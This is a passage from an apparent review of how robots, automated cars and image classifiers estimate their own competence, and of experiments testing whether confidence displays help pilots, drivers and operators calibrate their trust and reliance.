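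How early a robot can warn of trouble depends on what it monitors. In Conlon and colleagues' 2023 delivery simulation, the robot tracked the number of craters and dust patches in view, so it could reassess its confidence before it reached them. The researchers also made the task harder and then easier partway through, or the reverse, and the robot's confidence fell when the task got harder and rose when it got easier. Reporting improvement is useful because an operator who has taken over needs to know when to hand back control. The robot in the 2024 study monitored only its own position, so when a box blocked its path and it stopped automatically, the algorithm did not react until the robot had fallen behind its predicted progress.

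For the 2024 tests, Conlon and colleagues used a small wheeled robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. In one condition, the robot's model included a patch of rough ground on the route. In another, the model omitted the patch, and in a third, it omitted an obstacle that blocked the route. In the laboratory, sandbags served as the rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. The table gives the average surprise index over 20 runs in each condition, where 1 means everything went as predicted.

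| Condition | Simulation | Live robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index ranked the conditions in the same order in simulation and on the live robot, but it fell much less on the live robot. A threshold tuned in simulation may therefore be wrong for the real machine.

Conlon and colleagues also tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1 in a simulation with both rough ground and a wall. At 0, the robot assessed itself only once, before setting off, and at 1 it did so almost continuously. Higher thresholds reduced the error in the robot's outcome score (a correlation of −0.75) and increased the share of the task spent computing (0.86). A surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, and a full reassessment took 46.17 seconds, about 15,000 times as long. The researchers judged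 that thresholds near zero gave a good balance between error and computation. They suggest that a Mars rover might justify a more sensitive setting than a robot delivering food in San Francisco.

These error figures measure how closely the robot's occasional outcome assessments matched the same assessment repeated at every step, not whether the robot correctly predicted its own success. At the start of each run, both methods gave high confidence, although a wall missing from both their models lay across the route. Because the two agreed, the comparison counted the robot's initial confidence as accurate.

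Computing time is also a bigger problem than the correlations suggest. In the threshold tests the robot had a 60-second limit, but the clock stopped while it reassessed itself. If the clock had kept running, one 46-second reassessment would have used up three-quarters of the time. A car at 90 km/h would travel more than a kilometre in that time. A simpler model would be faster but might leave out whatever was about to go wrong. In ten live demonstrations, the 100-second limit included assessment time. Each time, the robot met an unexpected box and reported very bad confidence. The supervisor, who was the paper's first author, then steered it round the box.

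False alarms waste this time too. Even if a model is perfectly accurate, the index for any one quantity will fall below 0.05 in one check out of 20 by chance. With one check a second, that is three unnecessary triggers a minute. In the threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues guarded against overconfident predictions by keeping the predicted spread at one metre or more. This also makes the test less sensitive, because a robot half a metre out of place would then have an index of 0.62, which is too high to cause a trigger.

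### When the estimate shares the fault

All these methods rely on the machine's own data. If slush covers a car's camera, the software may miss a pedestrian and register an empty road. The model also predicts an empty road, so the surprise index stays high. The simulated journeys contain no pedestrian either, so they go smoothly and the outcome score is excellent. A second network has the same problem if it reads features from the same picture. The car then reports high confidence in a dangerous situation.

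Some faults can be detected. If the car had been tracking a pedestrian when the slush hit, the model would have predicted that she was still there, and her disappearance from the sensor readings would have been surprising. The dangerous faults are those that produce plausible readings or were present from the start.

The evidence for the surprise index does not cover such faults. In Conlon and colleagues' simulations, the robot always received its exact position. In the laboratory, a separate camera system measured its position, and the obstacles carried printed markers so the robot would recognise them. This was a sensible way to isolate the algorithm, but it means the tests paired correct observations with an incorrect model. Bad weather often produces incorrect observations.

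Israelsen and colleagues largely accept the objection. Their framework takes perception for granted, and they write that a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. They compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to recognize this. The framework offers some protection because a poor score for model quality should cast doubt on a good outcome score, and a person sets the standard of success. They call this protection limited because most of the data still comes from the machine's own model of its task.

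One remedy is a separate monitor that uses other signals. Robot "vitals" are physical signals whose changes can reveal that a machine is having difficulty. Another method, assumption-alignment tracking, checks whether the assumptions behind a robot's program still hold, such as that its wheels grip the floor. Either may detect trouble that the planner has missed. But Conlon and colleagues object that such monitors describe the robot's present state without predicting whether the task will fail, and a slipping wheel may not stop a delivery. Israelsen and colleagues warn that there may be so many assumptions that checking them all could take more computing than the program being checked. A monitor also can't detect what it doesn't measure, such as the fog that Dario and colleagues' check on the runway software missed.

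Novelty detection checks only whether the machine has been somewhere similar before. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) describe a robot that converts its camera view into a list of numbers and measures the distance *d* to the most similar view in its memory. The probability that it knows the place is exp(−*d*²/*S*²). They set *S* using a large collection of photographs of places, so that a typical photograph and its nearest neighbour, such as a park and a forest, give a probability of 0.5. Doubling the distance lowers the probability to 0.06. When the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and remembers the answer for similar places.

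Burghouts and colleagues had a person teach a system where it was competent to find people, using recorded images from a robot driving through an office building. The person told the system that it was competent in the corridors, where people stood in plain view, and incompetent in a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid them. On a second pass, the system recognised both places without help. The researchers give no error rates, so the trial shows only that the idea can work.

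Novelty detection partly answers the objection. Thick fog or a smeared lens may make a view look unlike anything in the robot's memory, and the robot can then ask for help without knowing what is wrong. But novelty detection still relies on the camera, and if the camera misses a person in a corridor, the robot sees a corridor like any other. The method also assumes that places that look alike are equally difficult, and that the person who answers the robot knows how well it performs there.

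Redundant sensors address the problem more directly, because different sensors fail in different weather. If radar picks up a moving object where the camera finds nothing, the disagreement is a warning. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. If the camera and the radar each miss 20% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of pedestrians. But if the radar instead misses 60% of the pedestrians the camera missed, perhaps because small, distant people are hard for both to detect, both miss the same 12%. Disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is right, and the sensors supply different information. Conlon and colleagues point out that lidar or radar may detect an obstacle more reliably than a camera but cannot tell a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, which matters when a robot is deciding whether it can drive over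 the obstacle.

The most independent check is a record of results that does not come from the machine. If a depot logs which parcels arrive, engineers can compare the log with the robot's earlier reports. Suppose the robot reports a 95% chance of success in fog, and four of its next ten foggy deliveries fail. If the report were right, four or more failures would occur in only about one in a thousand sets of ten deliveries, so even a short log can expose a large error. However, the log can expose the error only after the failures have happened, and only for conditions in which the robot has already operated.

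## Do pilots and drivers trust more accurately when shown the machine's confidence?

A machine's estimate of its own competence helps its human partner only if that person notices it and acts on it. Researchers have tested whether people do so, mostly in simulators, where an aircraft can ice up or a car can fail without hurting anyone. Most results favour live reports, but they are better evidence of how people act than of how accurate their trust is.

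### Pilots and an icing aid

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator while a neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half had a display showing the network's current confidence and how that confidence had recently changed.

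Ice on a wing or tailplane disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by doing nearly the opposite, pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps. Acting on the wrong diagnosis can therefore make the stall worse, so a diagnostic aid that is usually right is still dangerous if the pilot cannot tell when it is wrong.

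The pilots with live confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which may explain part of the difference in stalls. A pilot who sees that the aid was unsure has reason to doubt its diagnosis rather than continue with the same remedy.

These pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is closer to a real test of trust calibration than a questionnaire score, because the estimate and the accuracy share a scale. Oddly, the other group did worse despite knowing the aid's overall reliability from the start, perhaps because they gave more weight to the approaches they remembered than to the figure. The stalls and reversals are better evidence that pilots trusted the aid at the right moments, since a pilot could estimate its average accuracy well without doing so.

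Each group flew 420 approaches but had only 15 pilots, so a few unusually skilled ones could have noticeably affected the results. The benefit also depends on the accuracy of the aid's information, since pilots in an earlier icing experiment did badly when it was inaccurate.

### A face and seven bars

Most of the driving experiments concern cars that drive themselves but may signal the driver to take over at short notice. She may be reading or watching a film when the signal comes, so she may know little about the traffic.

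Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple report of uncertainty, a symbol of an uncertain face that appeared on the instrument panel in unclear situations. Some drivers in their simulator saw the symbol and others did not, and every driver experienced both more and less reliable automation while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer, and therefore safer, time to collision (the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it). They also knew more about the automation's fallibility and rated their trust in it higher. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) describes the times to collision as lower with the symbol, while still calling the result an improvement, but the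 original paper reports an increase.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some of them had a display of seven bars showing how able the car was to keep driving itself. These drivers took over faster when they needed to than the drivers without the bars, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

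The two displays made drivers safer or quicker but moved their trust ratings in opposite directions. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower ratings as a sign of better calibration, and they may be right, since a car that struggles in snow deserves less trust than one that doesn't. Beller and colleagues presented their higher ratings as a benefit too. These interpretations could both be correct if Helldin's drivers started with too much trust and Beller's with too little, but a rise or fall in average ratings is not enough to show that trust became better calibrated.

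Later researchers also disagree about how to interpret lower trust ratings. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that Helldin's bars may have reduced trust because they did not show drivers why the car was uncertain. They also cite work by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages lowered trust and lengthened interaction times. On this view, the lower trust is a design fault, but it could be a benefit if trust falls when the car becomes less competent and recovers afterwards. Researchers can find out by asking drivers about their trust several times during a drive.

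### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Transparency*, tested this with 34 drivers. Their simulated car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. The study compared a group that had a display with one that did not, and also compared each driver's responses as the fog thickened and thinned.

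The display was an animated heartbeat with a number. The heart beat 50 times a minute in the clearest conditions and 140 times in the thickest fog, with two steps in between, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because people's hearts speed up under stress, and because several levels of doubt are hard to distinguish in a face. (The drivers' own hearts took no notice of it.)

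The experimenter periodically asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely at that moment. Trust rose and fell with visibility only among drivers who had the display, even though the fog was visible through the windscreen. The other drivers may have been too absorbed in the tablet to notice the fog, or they may not have realised that it affects an automated car. The display corrected either problem, which is good evidence that a live report can give trust the temporal specificity that Lee and See described.

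The display also affected where drivers looked. In the 80 seconds before the car asked for help, conditions were clear for the first 40 and at their foggiest for the rest. Drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their viewing time on the road in the fog than in clear conditions, and 22 points less on the tablet. The other drivers' viewing did not change significantly. Halfway through the drive, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic. Drivers with the display answered more questions correctly than those without it.

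At the end of the drive, the car came within seven seconds of hitting a stopped vehicle and signaled the driver to take over while another vehicle was passing on the right.

| Average result | Without display | With display | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use of the controls | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes |

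The drivers with the display reached for the controls hardly any sooner, but they kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. Seven seconds at 70 mph is about 219 metres, so if the fog stayed at its thickest, the stopped vehicle came into sight only when it was less than three seconds away. Both groups had usually touched the controls by then. They seem to have differed in what they did next, as drivers who already knew where the other traffic was could choose a safe manoeuvre sooner.

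The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the 1.1-second gain, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing.

Time to first use of the controls is also a poor measure of safety on its own. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming back into the loop*, gave drivers different amounts of visual information while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers with less information resumed control more slowly, but they did not start evasive manoeuvres any later. The timing of those manoeuvres depended on how the situation on the road developed. This makes Helldin's faster takeovers slightly weaker evidence, and the collision margins that Beller and Kunze measured more valuable.

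### Did trust follow the car or the display?

Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display helped drivers calibrate their trust, but their study showed only that trust followed the display. The display's heartbeat depended on visibility alone, and the simulated car had no sensors that fog could degrade. The car drove without fault until the researchers made it fail.

A real car's competence would probably not fall as evenly as this heartbeat rises. The four visibility levels were about 1,006, 701, 396 and 91 metres, and each step down added 30 beats a minute. By the lidar formula for fog, an object 100 metres away would return about 55% of its clear-air signal at the first level, 43% at the second, 22% at the third and 0.14% at the last. If a car relied on lidar, most of its loss would come in the last step. A driver whose trust fell by equal amounts at each step would trust the car too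 little in the lighter fog and too much in the thickest.

The red flash is a second complication, because it alerted drivers to a change much as an ordinary alarm would, and the other group had no equivalent. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the interruption rather than the graded report. Heesen's simulator experiment with 50 participants, reported in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, somewhat reduces this concern. Drivers who received uncertainty information understood the automation better than drivers with conventional alarms, and adjusted their trust accordingly. For road safety, though, a well-timed alarm might still do most of what the heartbeat did.

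*Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) reports a small experiment that deliberately varied a car's displayed reliability independently of its performance. Twenty people sat in a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, in clear weather and in fog. The car sometimes pulled out towards an oncoming vehicle it had failed to detect, or waited for one that wasn't there. A strip of lights above the tablet where participants worked ran from red, for low reliability, to green. In the main parts of the drive, the car handled seven out of ten encounters correctly, whether the strip showed 10–50% or 50–90%.

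Eighteen of the 20 participants noticed no difference in how well the car drove, and there was none. Yet participants said they trusted it more when its lights were in the reddish range, which signaled lower confidence. This may be because the car kept succeeding while reporting poor odds, and so seemed better than it claimed, or because people gave it credit for admitting doubt. In either case, a questionnaire would have linked lower reported confidence to greater trust. All 20 also said that an automated car should tell its users how reliable it is, but wanting this information doesn't guarantee that people will use it well.

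### The cost of watching another screen

Drivers with the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort, but their answers to the other questions on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly. They complained in particular about having to check the display all the time. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their viewing time looking at it, and some of that time would otherwise have gone to the road.

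They also completed fewer visual searches than the other group, even when the display showed its lowest level of uncertainty. People buy an automated car largely to do other things in it, and Kunze and colleagues doubted that drivers would keep up the effort of watching such a display for long, especially if the car was driving safely. A driver who stops looking at the heartbeat loses most of its protection. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, warns that drivers busy with other tasks are likely to miss changes on any display they must look at directly.

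More detailed reports do not necessarily solve the problem. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes another simulator experiment, in which the car reported its uncertainty separately for functions such as steering and speed. This fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. Takeovers improved most among the least experienced drivers. In interviews, drivers described the extra workload as a major obstacle.

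*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched videos during simulated drives on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. The researchers compared a bar beside the video showing the car's uncertainty, interruptions of the video in uncertain situations, and both together. The interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road, and adding the bar strengthened this effect. The bar alone made their monitoring worse than having no report. A visible report can therefore fail to direct people's attention to the road, and when to show it matters as much as what it contains.

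### Three days of videos

A single session cannot show whether trust stabilises as people get used to a display. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos in the morning and evening for three days, as if commuting in a car that never needed their help. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs that computer-vision software had detected. An icon above each pedestrian showed whether the software expected that person to cross, expected them to stay on the pavement, or could not tell.

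Viewers' ratings of trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, and were higher in the evenings than in the mornings. But the software did not become more competent in that time, so the increase is not evidence that their trust became more accurate. The viewers may have started with too little trust and corrected it, or they may have grown used to the videos, none of which ended in a crash for them.

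Only the "unsure" icon directly reported the software's competence. The other overlays showed what the software had detected, and viewers had to infer its competence from visible mistakes, such as a badly fitting outline or a misplaced icon. Viewers had mixed reactions to these mistakes. They also asked to see the car's intended path and to have some way of intervening. Because they had no controls, they could neither rely on the car too much nor take over too late, so a video study like this can measure stated trust but not reliance or safety.

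### What a simulator can show

Simulators let researchers observe drivers' reliance on automation under controlled conditions. Every driver can face the same failure in the same fog, so researchers can fairly compare two groups that differ only in their displays. An equally controlled test on a public road would be dangerous, and failures there would be too rare to study this way.

The same control makes failures unrealistically common. Kunze and colleagues included only one failure in 20 minutes because repeated failures would misrepresent real cars, and they acknowledge that even one is too many to be realistic. Their drivers had also just practised emergency manoeuvres for 30 to 40 minutes. On a real motorway, a driver might see the displayed heartbeat speed up in a hundred patches of fog without any failure. She would then have good reason to ignore it, just as operators learn to ignore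 an alarm that is usually false. None of these driving experiments lasted long enough to show whether drivers start ignoring the display.

Some features of the test probably put the car at a disadvantage. It kept to 70 mph when visibility was 91 metres, although the British Highway Code gives 96 metres as the typical stopping distance at that speed. A well-designed automated car would slow down, which would give all drivers more time and might reduce the display's advantage. The fog also followed the same sequence for every driver, with the worst near the end, so fatigue and growing complacency may have affected the results.

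Absolute results from simulators, such as the number of seconds a driver had to spare, may not carry over to the road. Drivers on a test track who took back control after a request showed smaller after-effects of automation than simulator experiments had found, and none of them crashed. The difference between two displays is likely to carry over better, but that too is an assumption until someone tests it in real cars.

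### When looking away is safe

Helldin's drivers looked away from the road more when they had a display, perhaps partly to look at the display itself, but they still took over faster. Kunze's drivers gave the road more attention when the heartbeat was fast. Both patterns make sense when a report identifies the dangerous moments, because drivers can save their attention for difficult stretches of road.

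Whether the display better protects such a driver depends on how many failures it warns of before they begin. Suppose a driver watches the road 60% of the time without a display, and catches a failure only if she is watching when it begins. With a display, she watches 90% of the time during warnings and 40% of the time otherwise.

| Share of failures that come during a warning | Failures she catches with the display | Failures she catches without it |
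|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |

If *h* is the share of failures that come during warnings, the driver catches 40% + 50% × *h* of all failures and breaks even when *h* is 40%. The break-even point rises if she relaxes more between warnings. A driver who stops watching when the display shows high confidence catches only 90% × *h*, so she breaks even only when two-thirds of failures come during warnings.

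The heartbeat experiment tested only the favourable case, in which the car fails during a warning. The car failed once, while the display showed maximum uncertainty, and it also gave seven seconds' warning. Kunze and colleagues did not test a failure in clear weather, with the displayed heart beating slowly and no request to take over. A camera blinded by slush could cause such a failure.

Drivers respond poorly to failures they aren't warned about, even when nothing encourages them to relax. On a test track, a third of drivers supervising an assisted car responded late or not at all to a hazard the car gave no warning of, and crashed. Drivers who had learned to look up only when a display showed low confidence would probably have done worse.

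## Do people use robots and classifiers better when the machine assesses itself?

In the driving experiments, researchers controlled the displays rather than having the car estimate its own competence. Kunze's heartbeat display followed the visibility that the researchers had programmed, and Faltaous and colleagues chose their lights' colours without regard to how the car drove. Two other groups have let a machine assess itself and observed how people used the result, one with a simulated robot and the other with software that labels pictures. In both cases people made better use of the machine, but it is less clear which part of its report helped them.

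### A robot among craters

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the squares it had already explored. Craters trapped the robot and ended the task in failure in either mode. Debris threw the robot onto a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself, so participants had a good reason to take over when debris lay beside a crater.

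Participants could also abort the task. They began each task with five bonus points and lost all five if it failed, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand. Ten moves by hand therefore lost them one point, so those moves were worth making if they cut the risk of failure by more than 20 percentage points. Aborting was better than letting the robot continue alone if its chance of failure was above 60%.

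Each participant did about four tasks in which the robot reported its confidence and four in which it did not, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each set. The reports were sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got labels that the robot computed from 100 simulated runs of the task, while others got labels picked at random. Participants did not know which kind they had. The robot's driving also varied between participants. Some had a robot that followed a good plan, and others had one that chose its move at random half the time.

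The table shows the main results. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Failures | Trust in the robot's reliability | Trust in its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving against erratic driving | Fewer (V = 0.35) | Higher (d = 1.0) | Higher (d = 1.13) |
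| Computed reports against none | Fewer (V = 0.22) | No significant rise (p = 0.25) | No significant rise (p = 0.06) |

The V of 0.22 looks too high. The published test statistic and the number of outcomes give about 0.15, which most researchers would call a small effect.

Participants also aborted more often when they had a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the reports gave participants an idea of how hard the task was. Under the bonus rules, aborting after a "very bad" report could be the right decision, but on a real mission it would leave the job undone.

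The robot's driving performance changed participants' stated trust by a full standard deviation, but its reports on its own competence had almost no effect. Conlon and colleagues think this may be partly because the questionnaire asked about the robot's performance, and participants may have considered only its driving. An accurate report should also lower trust before a hard task and raise it before an easy one, but the questionnaire covered four tasks at once, so it would mostly miss both changes.

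### People or tasks?

The 155 participants produced 1,237 outcomes, about eight each, and Conlon and colleagues appear to have treated every outcome as independent. A cautious person is likely to be cautious in all eight tasks, so her eight outcomes contain less information than one outcome from each of eight people. The reduction in failures would probably remain significant after a correction for this, because its test statistic is 3.3 times the value needed for significance, and each person's outcomes would have to be very similar to inflate it that much.

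The trust results have a larger problem. The 155 participants each gave two sets of ratings, about 310 in total, but the comparison between good and erratic driving has about 1,150 degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed the number of ratings tested. The analysis seems to have counted each rating four times, once for every task in the set. Counting each rating once would roughly halve the test statistics. The effect of driving quality would still be highly significant, but the p-value for capability would rise from 0.06 to about 0.22, which is weak evidence that reports raise trust.

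The comparison with giving no report also does not show that the reports helped because they were accurate, since any report might have made participants pay more attention. Comparing computed reports with random ones would check this, but Conlon and colleagues plotted the outcomes for both without testing the difference.

The computed reports may also have contained little information about the robot itself. The robot planned in advance from a model of each map, so its report included information about ground the participant could not see. The simulations behind the report used the good driving plan, apparently even for participants whose robot drove erratically, so their forecasts were for a robot that drove better than theirs. The reports may have worked mainly as a warning about the terrain, in which case labeling some maps as difficult might have reduced failures just as much.

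### Control share as a measure of reliance

Conlon and colleagues also measured reliance, by recording who did the driving. Their "control proportion", or control share, is

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The control share runs from −1, when the participant makes every move, to +1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, the control share is 0.5.

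Participants did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence. The robot's share of control was significantly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "fair", "good" and "very good" ones. The same pattern appeared among the computed reports alone, which seem never to have included "fair". Participants still used automatic mode some of the time after the two worst labels. Conlon and colleagues wondered whether this showed a bias towards automation, but it may have been sensible, since driving by hand lost participants points and a robot that reports low confidence may still cross open ground safely.

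Participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. When the labels were random and had no connection with the map, people still gave the robot more of the driving if the label was good. Control share therefore shows that people acted on the reports, which a questionnaire cannot show, but not that they relied on the robot at the right moments. The lower failure rate with computed reports is indirect evidence that they did.

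Control share also ignores where each move happens. A participant who makes four of 40 moves has a control share of 0.8 whether she steers the robot past the only crater on the route or takes over on open ground and leaves the crater to the robot. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also assumes the robot's competence is fixed, so it may not suit a task in which the robot gets better or worse. A better measure would compare each switch of control with the robot's chance of failing at that point. A simulator could estimate that chance by replaying the same stretch many times.

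### Other experiments with robots

An experiment with the doughnut-delivery truck preceded Conlon's. Israelsen and colleagues describe a design in which some people supervised a simulated truck that reported its confidence and others supervised one that did not. Conlon and colleagues say that both trust and performance improved, and they call the results promising but preliminary.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), by the same team, also had people guide a robot online. This time the robot reported how well it would do relative to the operator's expectations. Operators who received the reports performed better, made more informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and trusted it more. The team's other paper found no significant effect on trust, so the effect on performance seems more dependable. Both studies come from one team and used similar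 tasks, so they support each other less than a replication by outsiders would.

In all these experiments the robot made its report before setting off. The 2024 demonstration, in which a supervisor steered a live robot around a cardboard box, is the team's only trial with a person in which the robot updated its report on the way. It also tested what happened after the supervisor had driven past the box and handed back control. The robot reassessed itself and reported "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it drive on to the goal.

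The demonstration is very weak evidence about how people use a robot's self-assessments. The supervisor had helped design the system and knew what the reports meant. The robot also stopped in front of the box by itself, so anyone watching could have seen that it needed help. Conlon and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and say full studies with human participants are still needed.

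A recent review gives some reason to pursue reports during a task. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) examined 104 experiments on teams of people and AI systems, some with robots, published between 2015 and 2025. They conclude that teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the machine and change how much they delegate as the task moves between phases. However, they did not grade the quality of the studies, so a weak experiment could count as much as a strong one. They also call for more research that follows teams over time, which none of the robot experiments here did.

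### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

In Conlon's experiment, a better report also came with better information about the terrain. Warmsley and colleagues at HRL Laboratories changed only how the machine assessed itself, keeping the task and the machine's accuracy the same. Their participants worked with two image classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One took its confidence from softmax, and the other from a second network trained to spot wrong labels.

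Each participant completed a session of 50 pictures with each classifier. For every picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type a label. The screen showed the classifier's label and confidence only after this decision, and the participant then rated their overall trust from 0 to 100. A running team score dropped whenever the participant stepped in when the classifier would have been right, or didn't step in when it was wrong.

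The classifier asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, which began at 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time one stepped in unasked. The first round, with eight participants, produced these averages:

| Result over 50 pictures | Softmax confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers (under-reliance) | 9.37 | 4.1 |
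| Machine errors left uncorrected (over-reliance) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Stated trust was about 34% higher for the classifier with trained self-assessment, and all the differences were statistically significant. In a second round with eight more participants, over- and under-reliance were again lower, team performance was again better, and trust was about 52% higher.

The gain in team accuracy follows from the fall in over-reliance. An 80% classifier gets ten of 50 pictures wrong. If participants leave 4.75 of those errors uncorrected, the team is right on 90.5% of the pictures, and if they leave 2.37, it is right on 95.3%. The reported scores are almost exactly the same, so people must have labelled nearly every picture correctly when they stepped in. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked clear, high-contrast pictures of ten familiar things such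 as cats and trucks. The machine's report mattered because participants had to act before they saw its label, so its request for help was their main clue to whether it was about to make a mistake.

The second round used a more elaborate system, in which one neural network predicted the participant's trust and another used that prediction and the classifier's confidence to decide when to ask for help. Warmsley and colleagues had trained the second network to predict whether a person would help, which is not quite the same as whether the classifier needed help. The trust prediction also drew on whether each label had been right. The system had that information because the pictures had known answers and participants reviewed every one, but a robot in the field would often lack it.

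All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory who had previous experience with AI. They may have understood confidence scores better than most people, and Warmsley and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise. Everyone used both classifiers, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between two groups of eight, but the size of the effects is still very uncertain with so few people. Participants also had no second task to do while supervising the classifier.

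### Was the extra trust deserved?

Better self-assessment made the confidence scores on the screen more accurate and improved the timing of the requests for help. Participants may have trusted the classifier more because of either change. To separate the two effects, Warmsley and colleagues would have needed two more versions, one with accurate scores but poorly timed requests and one with inaccurate scores but well-timed requests. The difference matters a good deal to an engineer who can add only a confidence display, though it may not matter to one who intends to install the whole system.

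The team score may also have raised trust. Under the scoring rule, the first-round averages work out to about 87 points for the classifier with trained self-assessment and 72 for the other. Participants saw the running score before every decision, so they had a reason to prefer the higher-scoring classifier even if they ignored its confidence.

Warmsley and colleagues describe the increase in trust as a by-product of calibration and say that their aim was not simply to inflate trust. Whether the higher ratings were more accurate depends on what participants were rating. If they were judging how often the classifier labelled a picture correctly, both classifiers should have received the same rating, because both were right 80% of the time. A 34% rise would then mean that participants misjudged at least one of them.

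A classifier that flags its own errors for human help more reliably is a better partner, even if its labels are no more accurate. Suppose two classifiers each label 40 pictures correctly and ten incorrectly. The first flags eight of its ten errors and four of its correct labels. Of the 38 labels it does not flag, 36 are correct, or 95%. The second flags only four of its errors and eight of its correct labels. It also leaves 38 labels unflagged, but only 32 of those are correct, or 84%. A person should trust the first classifier's unflagged labels more than the second's, and its flagged labels less, but one overall rating of trust cannot record both judgements.

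The changes in reliance are therefore better evidence than the ratings. Across the eight people in the first round, uncorrected errors fell from 38 to 19 and needless takeovers from 75 to 33. But a participant who obeyed every request without thinking would also make fewer mistakes with the better classifier, so although people and machine divided the work better, the improvement could have come almost entirely from the machine.

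### An earlier experiment that found no effect

Warmsley and colleagues modelled their task on an experiment that had a different result. In 2021, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues reported in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* that showing people a classifier's confidence did not raise their trust in it. They had expected it to, partly because Desai and colleagues had found that confidence cues helped people trust a navigating robot less when its confidence was low and more when it was high.

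Ingram and colleagues had 74 people, mostly students, check a classifier's labels for 160 pictures and replace any they thought wrong. The classifier was right on exactly half of the pictures, and the researchers had cropped and blurred half to make them hard to judge. Each participant used four screens in turn. One did not show the classifier's confidence, one showed it by colouring the label red, yellow or green, one gave it as a percentage, and one had a bar graph of the five most likely labels.

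Average trust ranged from 44.7 out of 100 with no confidence display to 47.5 with the percentage, a difference that was not statistically significant. The classifier was wrong half the time, so people had no good reason to trust it more. More importantly, the displays did not help people tell correct labels from incorrect ones. On clear pictures people needed little help, since they accepted 87% of the correct labels and 7% of the incorrect ones. On blurred pictures they accepted 60% and 31%, so a useful report could have improved many of their choices. Ingram and colleagues found no sign that the displays' effect differed between correct and incorrect labels, or between clear and blurred pictures.

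Participants still liked the confidence displays. Only 7% preferred the screen without confidence, and half chose the bar graph, although it slowed them down by nearly three seconds per picture. Participants also sometimes trusted the classifier without relying on its answer. When it labeled a rowboat a speedboat, most people replaced the label, but their trust stayed fairly high, presumably because they thought the mistake was forgivable.

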